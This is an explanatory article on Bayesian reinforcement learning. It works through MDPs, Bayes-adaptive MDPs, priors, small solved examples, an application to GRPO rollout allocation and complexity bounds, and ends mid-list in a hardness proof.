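# Bayesian reinforcement learning and the cost of acting optimally when the dynamics are unknown

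## Planning, learning and the price of finding out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent chooses one action after another, observes what follows, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the setting with an online shop. The shop suggests a product, and the customer adds something to the cart, keeps browsing or checks out. If the shop knew the probability of each response, it would only have to work out the best sequence of suggestions. Otherwise, it has to learn the probabilities from the same customers it is trying to sell to, and some of the suggestions it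 makes in order to learn will sell badly.

### Planning with known dynamics

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from $s$ to each next state $s'$ after taking action $a$. These probabilities are called the *dynamics*, or transition kernel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* assigns an action to every state.

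The *return* is the sum of the rewards over some number of steps, the *horizon*. With an infinite horizon that sum can be infinite, so it is common to shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes the return $r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots$. One can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the process survives another step. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The best achievable values, written $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

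$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action could lead to. Each state has one equation, and the unknowns are the values.

The textbook chapter *12.5 Decision Processes*, on artint.info, has an example small enough to solve by hand. Each weekend Sam is either healthy or sick and can party or relax. The discount factor is 0.8.

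| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| healthy | party | 10 | 0.7 |
| sick | relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| sick | party | 2 | 0.1 |

Partying is always more fun at the time, but it makes illness likelier. Suppose Sam parties when healthy and relaxes when sick. The two values then satisfy

$$V(h)=10+0.8\,[0.7\,V(h)+0.3\,V(s)],\qquad V(s)=0.8\,[0.5\,V(h)+0.5\,V(s)].$$

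The equation for sickness gives $V(s)=\tfrac{2}{3}V(h)$. Substituting this into the equation for health gives $0.28\,V(h)=10$, so health is worth 35.71 and sickness 23.81. We can check that the policy is optimal by changing one action at a time. Relaxing for one weekend when healthy gives 35.10, and partying for one weekend when sick gives 22.0. Both values are lower, so the Bellman equation holds in both states.

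That calculation began with a lucky guess, but *policy iteration* doesn't need one. It evaluates the current policy, uses those values to switch to any better action in each state, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose Sam starts by always partying, which is worth 31.54 starting healthy and 16.15 starting sick. Given those values, relaxing is better in both states, though only slightly when Sam is healthy (31.62 against 31.54). The next policy is therefore to always relax, which is worth 32.81 starting healthy and 21.88 starting sick. Partying once when healthy and then always relaxing is worth 33.6, so the third policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, which is optimal.

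Two states and two actions allow only four policies, few enough to try them all. A robot on a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves has about $10^{60}$, but policy iteration does not need to try them all. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, each round takes about $N^3$ arithmetic steps for the evaluation and $MN^2$ for the improvement, according to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, dating from 1995). In *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) proved that the number of rounds has a bound of order $\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the total number of actions, summed over states. The bound grows as the agent looks further ahead, since raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$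 from 5 to 100.

One can also write the whole problem as a linear program (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints), with one variable for each state and one constraint for each state-action pair. Linear programming solves any discounted MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits needed to write down the probabilities and rewards. The dependence on bits troubled researchers for decades. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, credit Yinyu Ye with removing it in 2011 for a fixed discount factor. The general case stayed open until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released papers that included a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the number of bits, as Kalai (2026) recounts in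 *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization. Littman and colleagues had already pointed out that it would carry over to MDPs.

Planning takes little computation for an MDP of moderate size with a complete transition table, but linear programming is not the preferred method for large MDPs. Littman and colleagues complained that the polynomial-time methods of their day were extremely slow in practice, and a running time polynomial in the number of states helps only while that number is manageable.

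### When the table is missing

Transition probabilities are rarely known in full. As Asadi and colleagues note, people build MDPs from data, so the probabilities are estimates. An agent that learns as it acts faces a further difficulty, because its own actions determine which data it gets. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that visits only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that concentrates on unfamiliar parts gives up reward it could have had now. This is the exploration–exploitation dilemma. It arises because each action yields both reward and information, and the action with the most reward may not be the most informative.

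Sam's problem shows the dilemma if we hide one entry of the table. Suppose Sam knows every number except $p$, the chance of staying healthy after a party. If Sam starts healthy, partying when healthy and relaxing when sick is worth $150/(7-4p)$, while always relaxing is worth 32.81 regardless of $p$. Partying when healthy is therefore better only if $p$ exceeds about 0.607. The true value of 0.7 is above this threshold, though not by much, and Sam can get evidence about $p$ only by going to a party while healthy.

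### Learning by counting

Bayes' rule governs how the evidence should change Sam's mind. If $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, then

$$P(\theta\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

$P(\theta)$ is the *prior*, the distribution before any data. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, or the current *belief*. We compute it by multiplying the prior probability of each value of $\theta$ by the probability of the data given that value, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

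The Beta distributions, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, are a convenient family of priors for one unknown probability $p$ because a Beta prior always yields a Beta posterior. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each party that leaves Sam healthy adds one to $\alpha$, and each one that leaves Sam sick adds one to $\beta$. The probability of staying healthy next time, averaged over the belief, is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. From a flat prior, one good outcome raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If Sam had started from Beta(10,10), which has the same average but the weight of twenty imagined observations, one good outcome would have raised it only to 0.52, and passing 0.607 would have taken six good outcomes in a row.

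When an action can lead to more than two next states, the Dirichlet distribution plays the same part. It has one count $\phi_i$ for each possible next state and a density proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\phi_i-1}$. Take the online shop, and suppose the retailer starts with counts of (1, 1, 1) for adding to the cart, browsing on and checking out after a certain advertisement. The customer browses on, the counts become (1, 2, 1), and the predicted probability of browsing on rises from a third to a half. An agent that knows none of its dynamics can keep one such list of counts for each row of the table, that is, for each pair of state and action. Learning a whole transition table then comes down to adding one to a single count at every step. (*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls them pseudo-counts, since the prior supplies some of them before anything has happened.)

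So learning the dynamics is easy, at least for small tables and priors of this kind. The hard part is choosing actions while accounting for what the agent will learn from them.

### What one party is worth

Suppose Sam is healthy and has the flat prior. The simplest approach is to put the prior's average, 0.5, into the table and solve the resulting MDP. Partying then has a value of 30 and relaxing has a value of 32.81, so Sam relaxes. Relaxing produces no evidence about parties, so Sam's belief about them never changes and Sam relaxes every weekend. If the true probability is 0.7, this policy loses 2.9 units of return compared with the optimal one.

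Now suppose Sam goes to one party and then always relaxes, whatever happens there. The expected return is $10+0.8\,(0.5\times 32.81+0.5\times 21.88)=31.88$. Experimenting and ignoring the result therefore yields 0.94 less than never going.

But Sam can use the result. If the party leads to illness, relax for good, with a value of 21.88. If it does not, the belief becomes Beta(2,1), and Sam parties from then on whenever healthy. Averaging $150/(7-4p)$ over that belief gives 36.21. The plan as a whole is worth

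$$10+0.8\,(0.5\times 36.21+0.5\times 21.88)=33.23,$$

which beats never going by 0.42. An action that looks like a mistake on current knowledge turns out to be the better choice once the plan includes what Sam will do with the answer.

This is not the best plan available, either, since Sam could, for example, keep count and give up partying after a bad run. An agent told the true $p$ at the start would party if $p$ exceeded 0.607 and relax if not, averaging 35.72 over the flat prior (close to the earlier 35.71 only by coincidence). This average is the *informed optimum*, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that no learner can beat it in expectation. A learner can equal it in degenerate cases, such as a prior that already puts all its weight on the truth. Otherwise even the best learner will tend to fall short, because, as *Planning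 to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) explains, it takes some actions to identify its environment that it would not have taken had it known. For Sam the shortfall is at most about 2.5 units, some of which is due to not being told $p$ rather than to a flaw in the learner.

### Chance and ignorance

Sam's next weekend is unpredictable for two reasons. Even if Sam knew that $p$ was 0.7, partying would still end in illness three times in ten. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and no amount of data reduces it. Sam is also unsure whether $p$ is 0.7 or 0.4, which is *epistemic* uncertainty and shrinks with more data. After 1,000 parties, 700 of them harmless, the standard deviation of Sam's belief about $p$ has fallen from 0.29 to about 0.014, but the chance of being ill after the next party is still 30%.

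Beta(1,1) and Beta(500,500) both give an even chance of staying healthy, so they are impossible to tell apart when looking only one step ahead. But they call for different behaviour. Under Beta(500,500), Sam is almost sure that $p$ is close to 0.5 and would lose 0.94 by partying while learning almost nothing, so it is better to relax. Under Beta(1,1), the party is worth trying. A planner that keeps only the average probability discards the information it needs to decide whether to explore.

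Another approach represents uncertainty without assigning probabilities to it. In the robust MDPs that Asadi and colleagues study, the planner knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities and plans for the worst member of it. If Sam's estimate is 0.7, give or take 0.1, the worst case is 0.6, which is just under the threshold, so Sam relaxes. That may be right where a bad outcome is intolerable. But the set stays the same size throughout the plan, so this method leaves out the value of the evidence Sam would gain from a party, which was the whole reason for going.

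### The missing table as a hidden state

A model from the 1960s already covers agents that must act without seeing everything relevant. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation instead, whose probabilities depend on the state and the action, and it keeps a belief over the states it might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief changes from $b$ to

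$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Omega(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

where $\Omega$ gives the observation probabilities. The sum moves the old belief forward through the dynamics, and the factor in front applies Bayes' rule to what the agent saw. In the shop, the hidden part might be the customer's age, with only the cart on view.

Unknown dynamics fit this mould. As *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out, one adds the unknown transition parameters to the state. Sam's full state is then the pair of current health, which Sam can see, and $p$, which Sam cannot. What is peculiar about $p$ as a hidden state is that it never moves, so there is nothing to carry forward, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule applied to each observed transition. (Some models let the hidden part change between tasks. In the hidden-parameter MDPs that *Ada-Diffuser*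 (2026) describes, it is fixed for one episode only.)

A POMDP is in turn an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, and the update rule determines how likely each next belief is, so the Bellman equation applies again. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that this brings no computational advantage. In Sam's case, there are two states of health but infinitely many possible beliefs about $p$. When the hidden part is the transition table, the resulting problem is called the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

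## Writing the problem down as a Bayes-adaptive MDP

The idea of treating an agent's knowledge as part of its state is much older than the name "Bayes-adaptive MDP". In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) ranked control problems by how much the controller knows at the start. The ranking runs from processes with certain outcomes, through processes with known probabilities, to "second-level processes", whose probabilities are fixed but unknown. For second-level processes, they proposed a state that combines the physical state with an "information pattern", the controller's current distribution over the possible outcomes of its decisions. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* credits them with the earliest formulation of Bayesian reinforcement learning.

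The proposal had a practical problem. The value of a state now depended on a whole probability distribution, and nobody can tabulate a function of every possible distribution. Bellman and Kalaba showed a way round this with a system that receives a push at each step with unknown probability $p$. After $m$ steps with a push and $n$ without, Bayes' rule turns any prior density $g(p)$ into one proportional to $p^m(1-p)^n g(p)$. Given the prior, the two counts therefore fix the belief, and the state shrinks to three numbers: the position of the system, $m$ and $n$. (A footnote adds that a Beta prior would have analytical advantages.)

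Silver's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963) applied the approach to problems with several states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues recommend Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), a book based on a doctoral thesis, as an overview of the period. The theory was more advanced than the computation. According to van Hee (1978), Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970 that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one, while Martin's numerical examples took a great deal of computing time with only two states and two actions. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from Duff's thesis *Optimal learning* (2002), which kept the full Bayesian formulation and approximated its solution with simulation methods from reinforcement learning.

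### Building the model

In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) build the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) from an MDP whose states, actions and rewards are known but whose dynamics are not.

The states of a Bayes-adaptive MDP are *hyperstates* $(s,\phi)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $\phi$ is the full set of Dirichlet counts, which represent the belief. For Sam's weekends and a flat prior, the starting hyperstate is (healthy; 1, 1), where the two numbers are the counts for staying healthy and for falling ill after a party. The actions and the reward $R(s,a)$ stay the same whatever the belief.

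The transitions take more care, because both parts of the hyperstate move. The physical part moves with the *averaged transition probability*, which is the probability of reaching $s'$ under each possible table $\theta$, weighted by the belief $b$ in that table:

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)=\int P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,b(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

For Dirichlet counts this integral is simply the count for $s'$ divided by the sum of the counts in that row. The belief then moves without any further element of chance. Once the agent has seen which $s'$ came up, Bayes' rule allows exactly one new belief, written $U(\phi,s,a,s')$, which has one more in the matching count and the same numbers everywhere else. Together,

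$$P^+(s',\phi'\mid s,\phi,a)=\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}\quad\text{if }\phi'=U(\phi,s,a,s'),\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

This formula contains no unknown quantity. The next hyperstate also depends only on the current hyperstate and the action, so the Markov property holds and the usual Bellman equation applies:

$$V^*(s,\phi)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}\,V^*\big(s',U(\phi,s,a,s')\big)\Big].$$

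Unlike the shortcut that kept Sam at home for good, the BAMDP uses each averaged probability for one step only. From a flat prior, the chance of a harmless party is 1/2. After one harmless party it rises to 2/3, so the chance of two in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is also the average of $p^2$ over the flat prior. A table with the probability fixed at 1/2 would wrongly give 1/4.

When Sam is healthy with counts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the equation compares two quantities:

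$$\text{relax: }\;7+0.8\,[0.95\,V(h;\alpha,\beta)+0.05\,V(s;\alpha,\beta)]$$

$$\text{party: }\;10+0.8\Big[\tfrac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}V(h;\alpha+1,\beta)+\tfrac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}V(s;\alpha,\beta+1)\Big]$$

Relaxing leaves the counts alone and partying changes them. The value of information enters the calculation through that difference and nowhere else.

Ross and colleagues note that the standard theory still applies, so a deterministic optimal policy exists. The counts can grow without bound, but the agent can reach only finitely many hyperstates in a finite number of steps. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that an exact solution from any given starting point is then possible. The same construction works if the rewards are also unknown. The hyperstate then includes a belief about the rewards, and the expected reward under that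 belief replaces $R(s,a)$.

### Exploration without an exploration rule

Most practical reinforcement learning methods explore by following a rule that the designer adds. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent takes a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the apparently best action otherwise. Ross and colleagues object that such exploration is random and does not focus on what the agent needs to learn. The agent would keep taking random actions even after a thousand trials had shown which action was best.

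A BAMDP needs no such device, and its reward function contains no bonus for learning. An informative action is worth more only because it leads to hyperstates from which the agent can expect to collect more reward. If what the agent learns could not change any later decision, or if too few steps remain to use it, the information adds nothing to the action's value. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues argue that because the point of balancing exploration against exploitation is to maximise total reward, the policy that maximises total reward over beliefs has the best balance by definition. They add that this assumes an accurate prior and exact computation, which are rarely available in practice.

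### Three steps, worked in full

Suppose an agent chooses three times between two actions, with no discounting. "Safe" always gives a reward of 0.55. "Risky" gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the prior on $p$ is flat. There is only one physical state, so a hyperstate consists of the belief about $p$ and the number of steps left. Ten hyperstates are reachable.

| Steps left | Risky results so far | Belief | Safe now | Risky now | Value of the hyperstate |
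|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | Beta(1,1) | 1.658 | 1.725 | 1.725 (risky) |
| 2 | one win | Beta(2,1) | 1.217 | 1.350 | 1.350 (risky) |
| 2 | one loss | Beta(1,2) | 1.100 | 0.883 | 1.100 (safe) |
| 2 | none | Beta(1,1) | 1.100 | 1.108 | 1.108 (risky) |
| 1 | two wins | Beta(3,1) | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.750 (risky) |
| 1 | a win and a loss | Beta(2,2) | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 (safe) |
| 1 | two losses | Beta(1,3) | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.550 (safe) |
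| 1 | one win | Beta(2,1) | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.667 (risky) |
| 1 | one loss | Beta(1,2) | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.550 (safe) |
| 1 | none | Beta(1,1) | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 (safe) |

We fill in the table from the bottom. With one step left there is nothing to learn for, so the agent compares 0.55 with the average of its belief. With two steps left and one win behind it, risky pays 2/3 on average and leads to Beta(3,1) with probability 2/3 and to Beta(2,2) with probability 1/3:

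$$\tfrac23+\tfrac23\times0.750+\tfrac13\times0.550=1.350.$$

Safe would pay 0.55 and leave the belief at Beta(2,1), for a total of $0.55+0.667=1.217$. At the start, risky is worth

$$0.5+0.5\times1.350+0.5\times1.100=1.725,$$

and safe is worth $0.55+1.108=1.658$.

The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to choose risky until it first fails and safe from then on. We can check its value without the Bellman equation. The chances of at least one, two and three wins in a row are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to an expected reward of 1.083. A loss on the first try (probability 1/2) leaves two safe steps, and a win followed by a loss (probability 1/6) leaves one. These safe steps add 0.642 in expectation, so the total is again 1.725.

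An agent that solved the problem with $p$ fixed at its average of 0.5 would always choose safe and earn 1.650. The optimal policy's first risky choice has an expected immediate reward 0.05 lower than safe, but the policy still earns 0.075 more in total. The informed optimum, which an agent that knew $p$ would earn on average, is three times the average of the larger of $p$ and 0.55, or 1.954. The optimal policy earns 0.229 less than this because it has to learn about $p$ by acting.

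The belief Beta(1,1) appears three times in the table. The safe action is optimal with one step left, but the risky action is better with two steps left (1.108 against 1.100) and with three (by 0.067). The calculation contains no rule about when to explore. It assumes that the agent observes every payoff accurately, so these values would change if an adversary could falsify the reports.

The optimal policy earns more on average than always choosing safe exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.55. At $p=0.3$, for example, it earns 1.30 and always choosing safe earns 1.65. Van Hee observes that, outside trivial cases, no strategy is best for every value of the unknown parameter, so one has to choose a criterion. The minimax criterion is based only on the worst value, here $p=0$, and leads to always choosing safe. The Bayes criterion averages over the prior, which van Hee interprets as weights for how much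 each possible value matters to the decision maker.

### Choosing the prior

The weights matter when there is little data. Replacing the flat prior in the example with Beta(10,10) keeps the average at 0.5, but two wins in a row would then raise it only to 0.545. That is still below 0.55, so no result could change the agent's choice in time, and it chooses safe throughout. With Beta(½,½), which favours extreme values of $p$, a single win raises the average to 0.75, and the problem is worth 1.806.

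A modeller can base the prior on data from similar tasks or on an opinion about the mean and spread. An expert who expects $p$ to be about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, should use Beta(14,6), which has that mean and standard deviation. When the modeller has no such knowledge, Ross and colleagues consider an uninformative prior the safe choice. They mention the flat prior but prefer Jeffreys' prior, which is Beta(½,½) for a single probability, because it does not depend on how one parameterises the problem. For a whole transition table, the modeller must also decide how evidence about one part of the table should affect beliefs about the rest.

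**A finite list of candidate models.** *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* assumes that the agent has a known, finite list of possible MDPs and that the true one is on it. The belief is then one weight per candidate. Say a robot's floor is dry, wet or icy, with slip probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and all three are equally likely at first. One slip raises the probability of ice from 1/3 to 2/3 for every cell of the floor, including cells the robot has never visited. A few observations may be enough to identify the true MDP, and after that the agent needs only the best policy for that MDP. The drawback is that the true MDP must be on the list. If half the floor is dry and the other half icy, no candidate fits, and Bayes' rule can never give weight to the correct model because it started with none.

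Most authors, including Ross and colleagues, give each state-action pair its own Dirichlet prior over next states and treat these priors as independent. Learning then takes very little computation, because each observed transition adds one to a single count. The prior also rules out no transition probabilities, so the belief about a pair converges on the true values as long as the agent keeps visiting that pair.

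But a slip in one cell now gives no information about the next cell. The robot on a grid of 100 cells with four moves needs 40,000 counts, and it has to try every move in every cell to learn them all. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) identifies another problem. Most actions can lead to only a few next states, but with a large state space a Dirichlet prior may need many examples before it assigns the rest a low probability. If all 100 cells start with a count of one and a move leads to the same cell 100 times in a row, the predicted probability of that cell is 101/200, so almost half the probability still lies on cells the move has never reached. Starting counts of 0.01 raise the prediction to 99%, but then a single observation moves it from 1% to 50.5%, whether or not the outcome was typical.

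Ghavamzadeh and colleagues mention another drawback, that a Dirichlet distribution can express only one peak. An engineer who thinks a valve works either nearly always or hardly ever would want two. A mixture of Dirichlets can approximate any prior as closely as one likes, but it needs a set of counts and a weight for every component.

A structured prior falls between a short list of models and a table of unrelated rows, because it lets rows share their unknowns. Van Hee's model sorts the state-action pairs into groups and gives each group one unknown distribution. One group per pair gives the ordinary table, while a single group for all pairs covers stock control, where the state is the number of items in store and the unknown is the daily demand. If a shop has 50 stock levels and 10 order sizes, independent Dirichlets would require 500 lists of counts, and most would still be empty after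 a month. If demand does not depend on the stock, one list is enough, and after 30 days it holds 30 observations that apply at every stock level. The agent has to observe the demand itself, since the change in stock may not reveal it.

If full shelves make people buy more, demand depends on the stock level, and a shop that pools sales figures across stock levels grows confident in a distribution that fits none of them. One response is to treat the structure as unknown too. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe priors over how states cluster and over the graph of which variables influence which. Adding one to a count no longer updates the belief, and the work on graphs that they describe samples structures by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of drawing from distributions that are too complex to write out.

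### When the physical state is hidden as well

So far the agent has always known which transition occurred. A doctor, however, sees a patient's symptoms but not the illness, and may be unsure both how the illness responds to treatment and how reliably the symptoms indicate it. Ross and colleagues extend the BAMDP to such cases by adding a second set of counts, $\psi$, for the observation channel, the probabilities that link what happens to what the agent observes. Because the agent does not see the transition itself, it does not know which counts to raise.

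Their solution tracks every sequence of hidden states that could have occurred. Each sequence would have produced its own counts, so the belief becomes a weighted list of triples $(s,\phi,\psi)$. After each action and observation, for each triple and possible next state, the agent increments the matching counts and multiplies the weight by the probabilities of that transition and observation under the old counts. It then rescales the weights to sum to one.

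Suppose Sam cannot tell whether the party did any harm and relies on a test known to be right 80% of the time. Sam was certainly healthy before the party, the prior is flat, and the test result is "healthy". The list then contains (healthy, Beta(2,1)) with weight 0.8 and (sick, Beta(1,2)) with weight 0.2. The average of $p$ over the list is 0.6. Seeing a good outcome directly would have raised it to 0.67, so the agent still learns from an unreliable test, but more slowly.

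The resulting problem is a partially observable MDP with known dynamics. An optimal policy for it balances learning the model, working out the current state and collecting reward. The list of possible states and counts can grow quickly. Ross and colleagues prove that it has at most $|S|^{t+1}$ entries after $t$ steps, which is about two million for two hidden states and 20 steps. They propose keeping only a fixed number of entries, for example the most probable ones. They also prove that capping the counts causes a bounded loss of value, because adding one to an already large count hardly changes the probabilities.

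### Sharing out training attempts

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayes-adaptive MDP to the training of language models. In GRPO, a common training method, the language model makes several attempts at each question, called rollouts. Each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for their question. If all attempts at a question get the same score, none is above average and they contribute nothing to training. Every question usually gets the same number of attempts, but a small Llama model needed at least eight to get a correct answer on more than 28% of the questions in the MATH dataset.

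Here, each action chooses which question gets the next attempt. The unknowns are the model's chances of success on each question, each with a Beta(1,1) prior. The hyperstate consists only of each question's counts of successes and failures. The reward is zero until the budget runs out, when the agent receives a score for the whole batch. In the main experiments, this score is the smallest variance of results on any question, which is zero as long as some question has only successes or only failures.

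For example, a policy may have one attempt left and two questions to choose from. The first question has one success and one failure so far, and the second has two successes. Another attempt at the first cannot raise the score above zero. Another attempt at the second has a 1/4 chance of failing under Beta(3,1), which would raise the score to 2/9, so the policy chooses the second. It therefore spends attempts on questions that the model keeps getting right, because a mistake would give the model something to learn from. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues observed this in training.

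They compared the policy against equal allocation for three versions of GRPO on 14 combinations of model and dataset. The policy had higher accuracy in all 42 comparisons, by between 0.15 and 11.2 percentage points. Their tables list one accuracy per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be noise, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all 42. Gains were larger on datasets whose questions varied more in difficulty, as expected if the allocation is responsible.

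The policy is Bayes-optimal only for the score and prior it was given. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six scores, and none was best everywhere. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 48.6% depending on the score, compared with 42.6% for equal allocation. The flat prior also discards whatever earlier training revealed about a question. One reason to discard it is that the model's chances of success change with every update, but a question that was recently hopeless for the model is probably still hard.

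Because the prior is the same every time, they could solve the BAMDP once before training and store the best action for every hyperstate in a lookup table. In one of their setups, each processor distributes 16 attempts over four questions, which gives 735,471 possible combinations of counts. With eight questions and 32 attempts, there would be more than two trillion.

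## Judging whether an exact solution is affordable

In principle, the methods that solve an ordinary MDP also solve a Bayes-adaptive one. Whether they finish in time depends mostly on the number of hyperstates, which one can usually estimate before writing any code.

### Counting hyperstates

An agent that knows nothing about the dynamics of an environment with 5 states and 2 actions faces 10 possible results at each step (2 actions times 5 next states). Over 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories. A computer that handled a billion histories per second would need about 3,200 years to go through them.

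Many of these histories lead to the same belief, because Dirichlet counts record how often each transition has occurred but not in what order. The transition table has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 cells, and the number of ways to spread 20 transitions over 50 cells is

$$\binom{69}{20}\approx 1.2\times10^{17}.$$

The true number is lower because the transitions must form a path. The starting state and the counts determine the agent's current state, so there is no need to multiply by the 5 states. At the same speed, the computation would now take just under four years, but storing eight bytes per hyperstate would require nearly an exabyte.

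In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto recall that Bellman called this difficulty the "problem of the expanding grid", and they describe the growth as exponential in the horizon. The number of histories does grow exponentially. If the planner merges histories with equal counts, the growth is polynomial for a table of fixed size, with degree one less than the number of cells. Here the degree is 49, so the problem still grows very quickly with the horizon after merging.

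The number of unknowns matters much more than the number of states. In the chain problem, which *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) uses as a test, five states form a row. One action moves the agent a step along the row and gives a reward of 10 at the far end, while the other sends it back to the start and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and carries out the action it didn't choose. If it knows everything except the slip probability, its belief depends only on how many of its steps were slips. After 20 steps, that number has 21 possible values, which with five states gives at most 105 hyperstates.

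| Problem | Steps | Histories | Hyperstates at the end, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one unknown slip probability | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 105 |
| Sam's weekends, one unknown probability | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 462 |
| 2 states and 4 actions, nothing known | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.3 million |
| Chain, nothing known | 20 | 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The chain with one unknown has only 2.5 million hyperstates over 1,000 steps, so an ordinary laptop can solve it exactly.

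With an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, the planner also needs a cutoff step $H$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, ignoring everything after step $H$ omits at most $\gamma^H R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of discounted reward. Sam's problem has $\gamma=0.8$ and rewards of up to 10, so this bound falls below 0.1 at $H=28$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would take 917 steps.

### Hard in general

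Almost certainly, no algorithm can solve BAMDPs in general without visiting every hyperstate, even though policy iteration can solve an MDP without trying every policy. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, studied hidden-model MDPs, in which the agent sees the physical state and the true model is one of a finite list. These are BAMDPs with a finite list of candidate models, except that the rewards may also differ between candidates. The paper proves that with a finite horizon, deciding whether some policy has a value above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete.

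PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. It includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, including those in NP. Few people expect such an algorithm to exist, though nobody has proved that it can't.

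The hidden-model problem belongs to PSPACE because a program can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a running total at each level. For the 20-step example, it stores about 20 partial results but still has to work through all $10^{20}$ histories.

To show that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, Chadès and colleagues start from a problem that Conitzer and Sandholm introduced in 2003, in which queries are chosen to identify a hidden state. Suppose a mechanic knows that an engine has one of $n$ equally likely faults. Each test has several possible readings, and each reading is compatible with some of the faults. The readings compatible with the actual fault are equally likely. Identifying fault $i$ with certainty is worth $u_i$, and there is time for $N$ tests. The question is whether any plan for choosing the tests has an expected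 value of at least $G$. A good plan chooses each test based on the earlier readings, and the number of possible sequences of readings grows exponentially with $N$.

The translation into a hidden-model MDP works as follows:

- Each possible fault becomes a candidate model.
- The physical state is the latest reading.
- The actions are the tests, plus one announcement for each fault.
- Under candidate $i$, a test leads with equal probability to each of its readings that is compatible with fault $i$.
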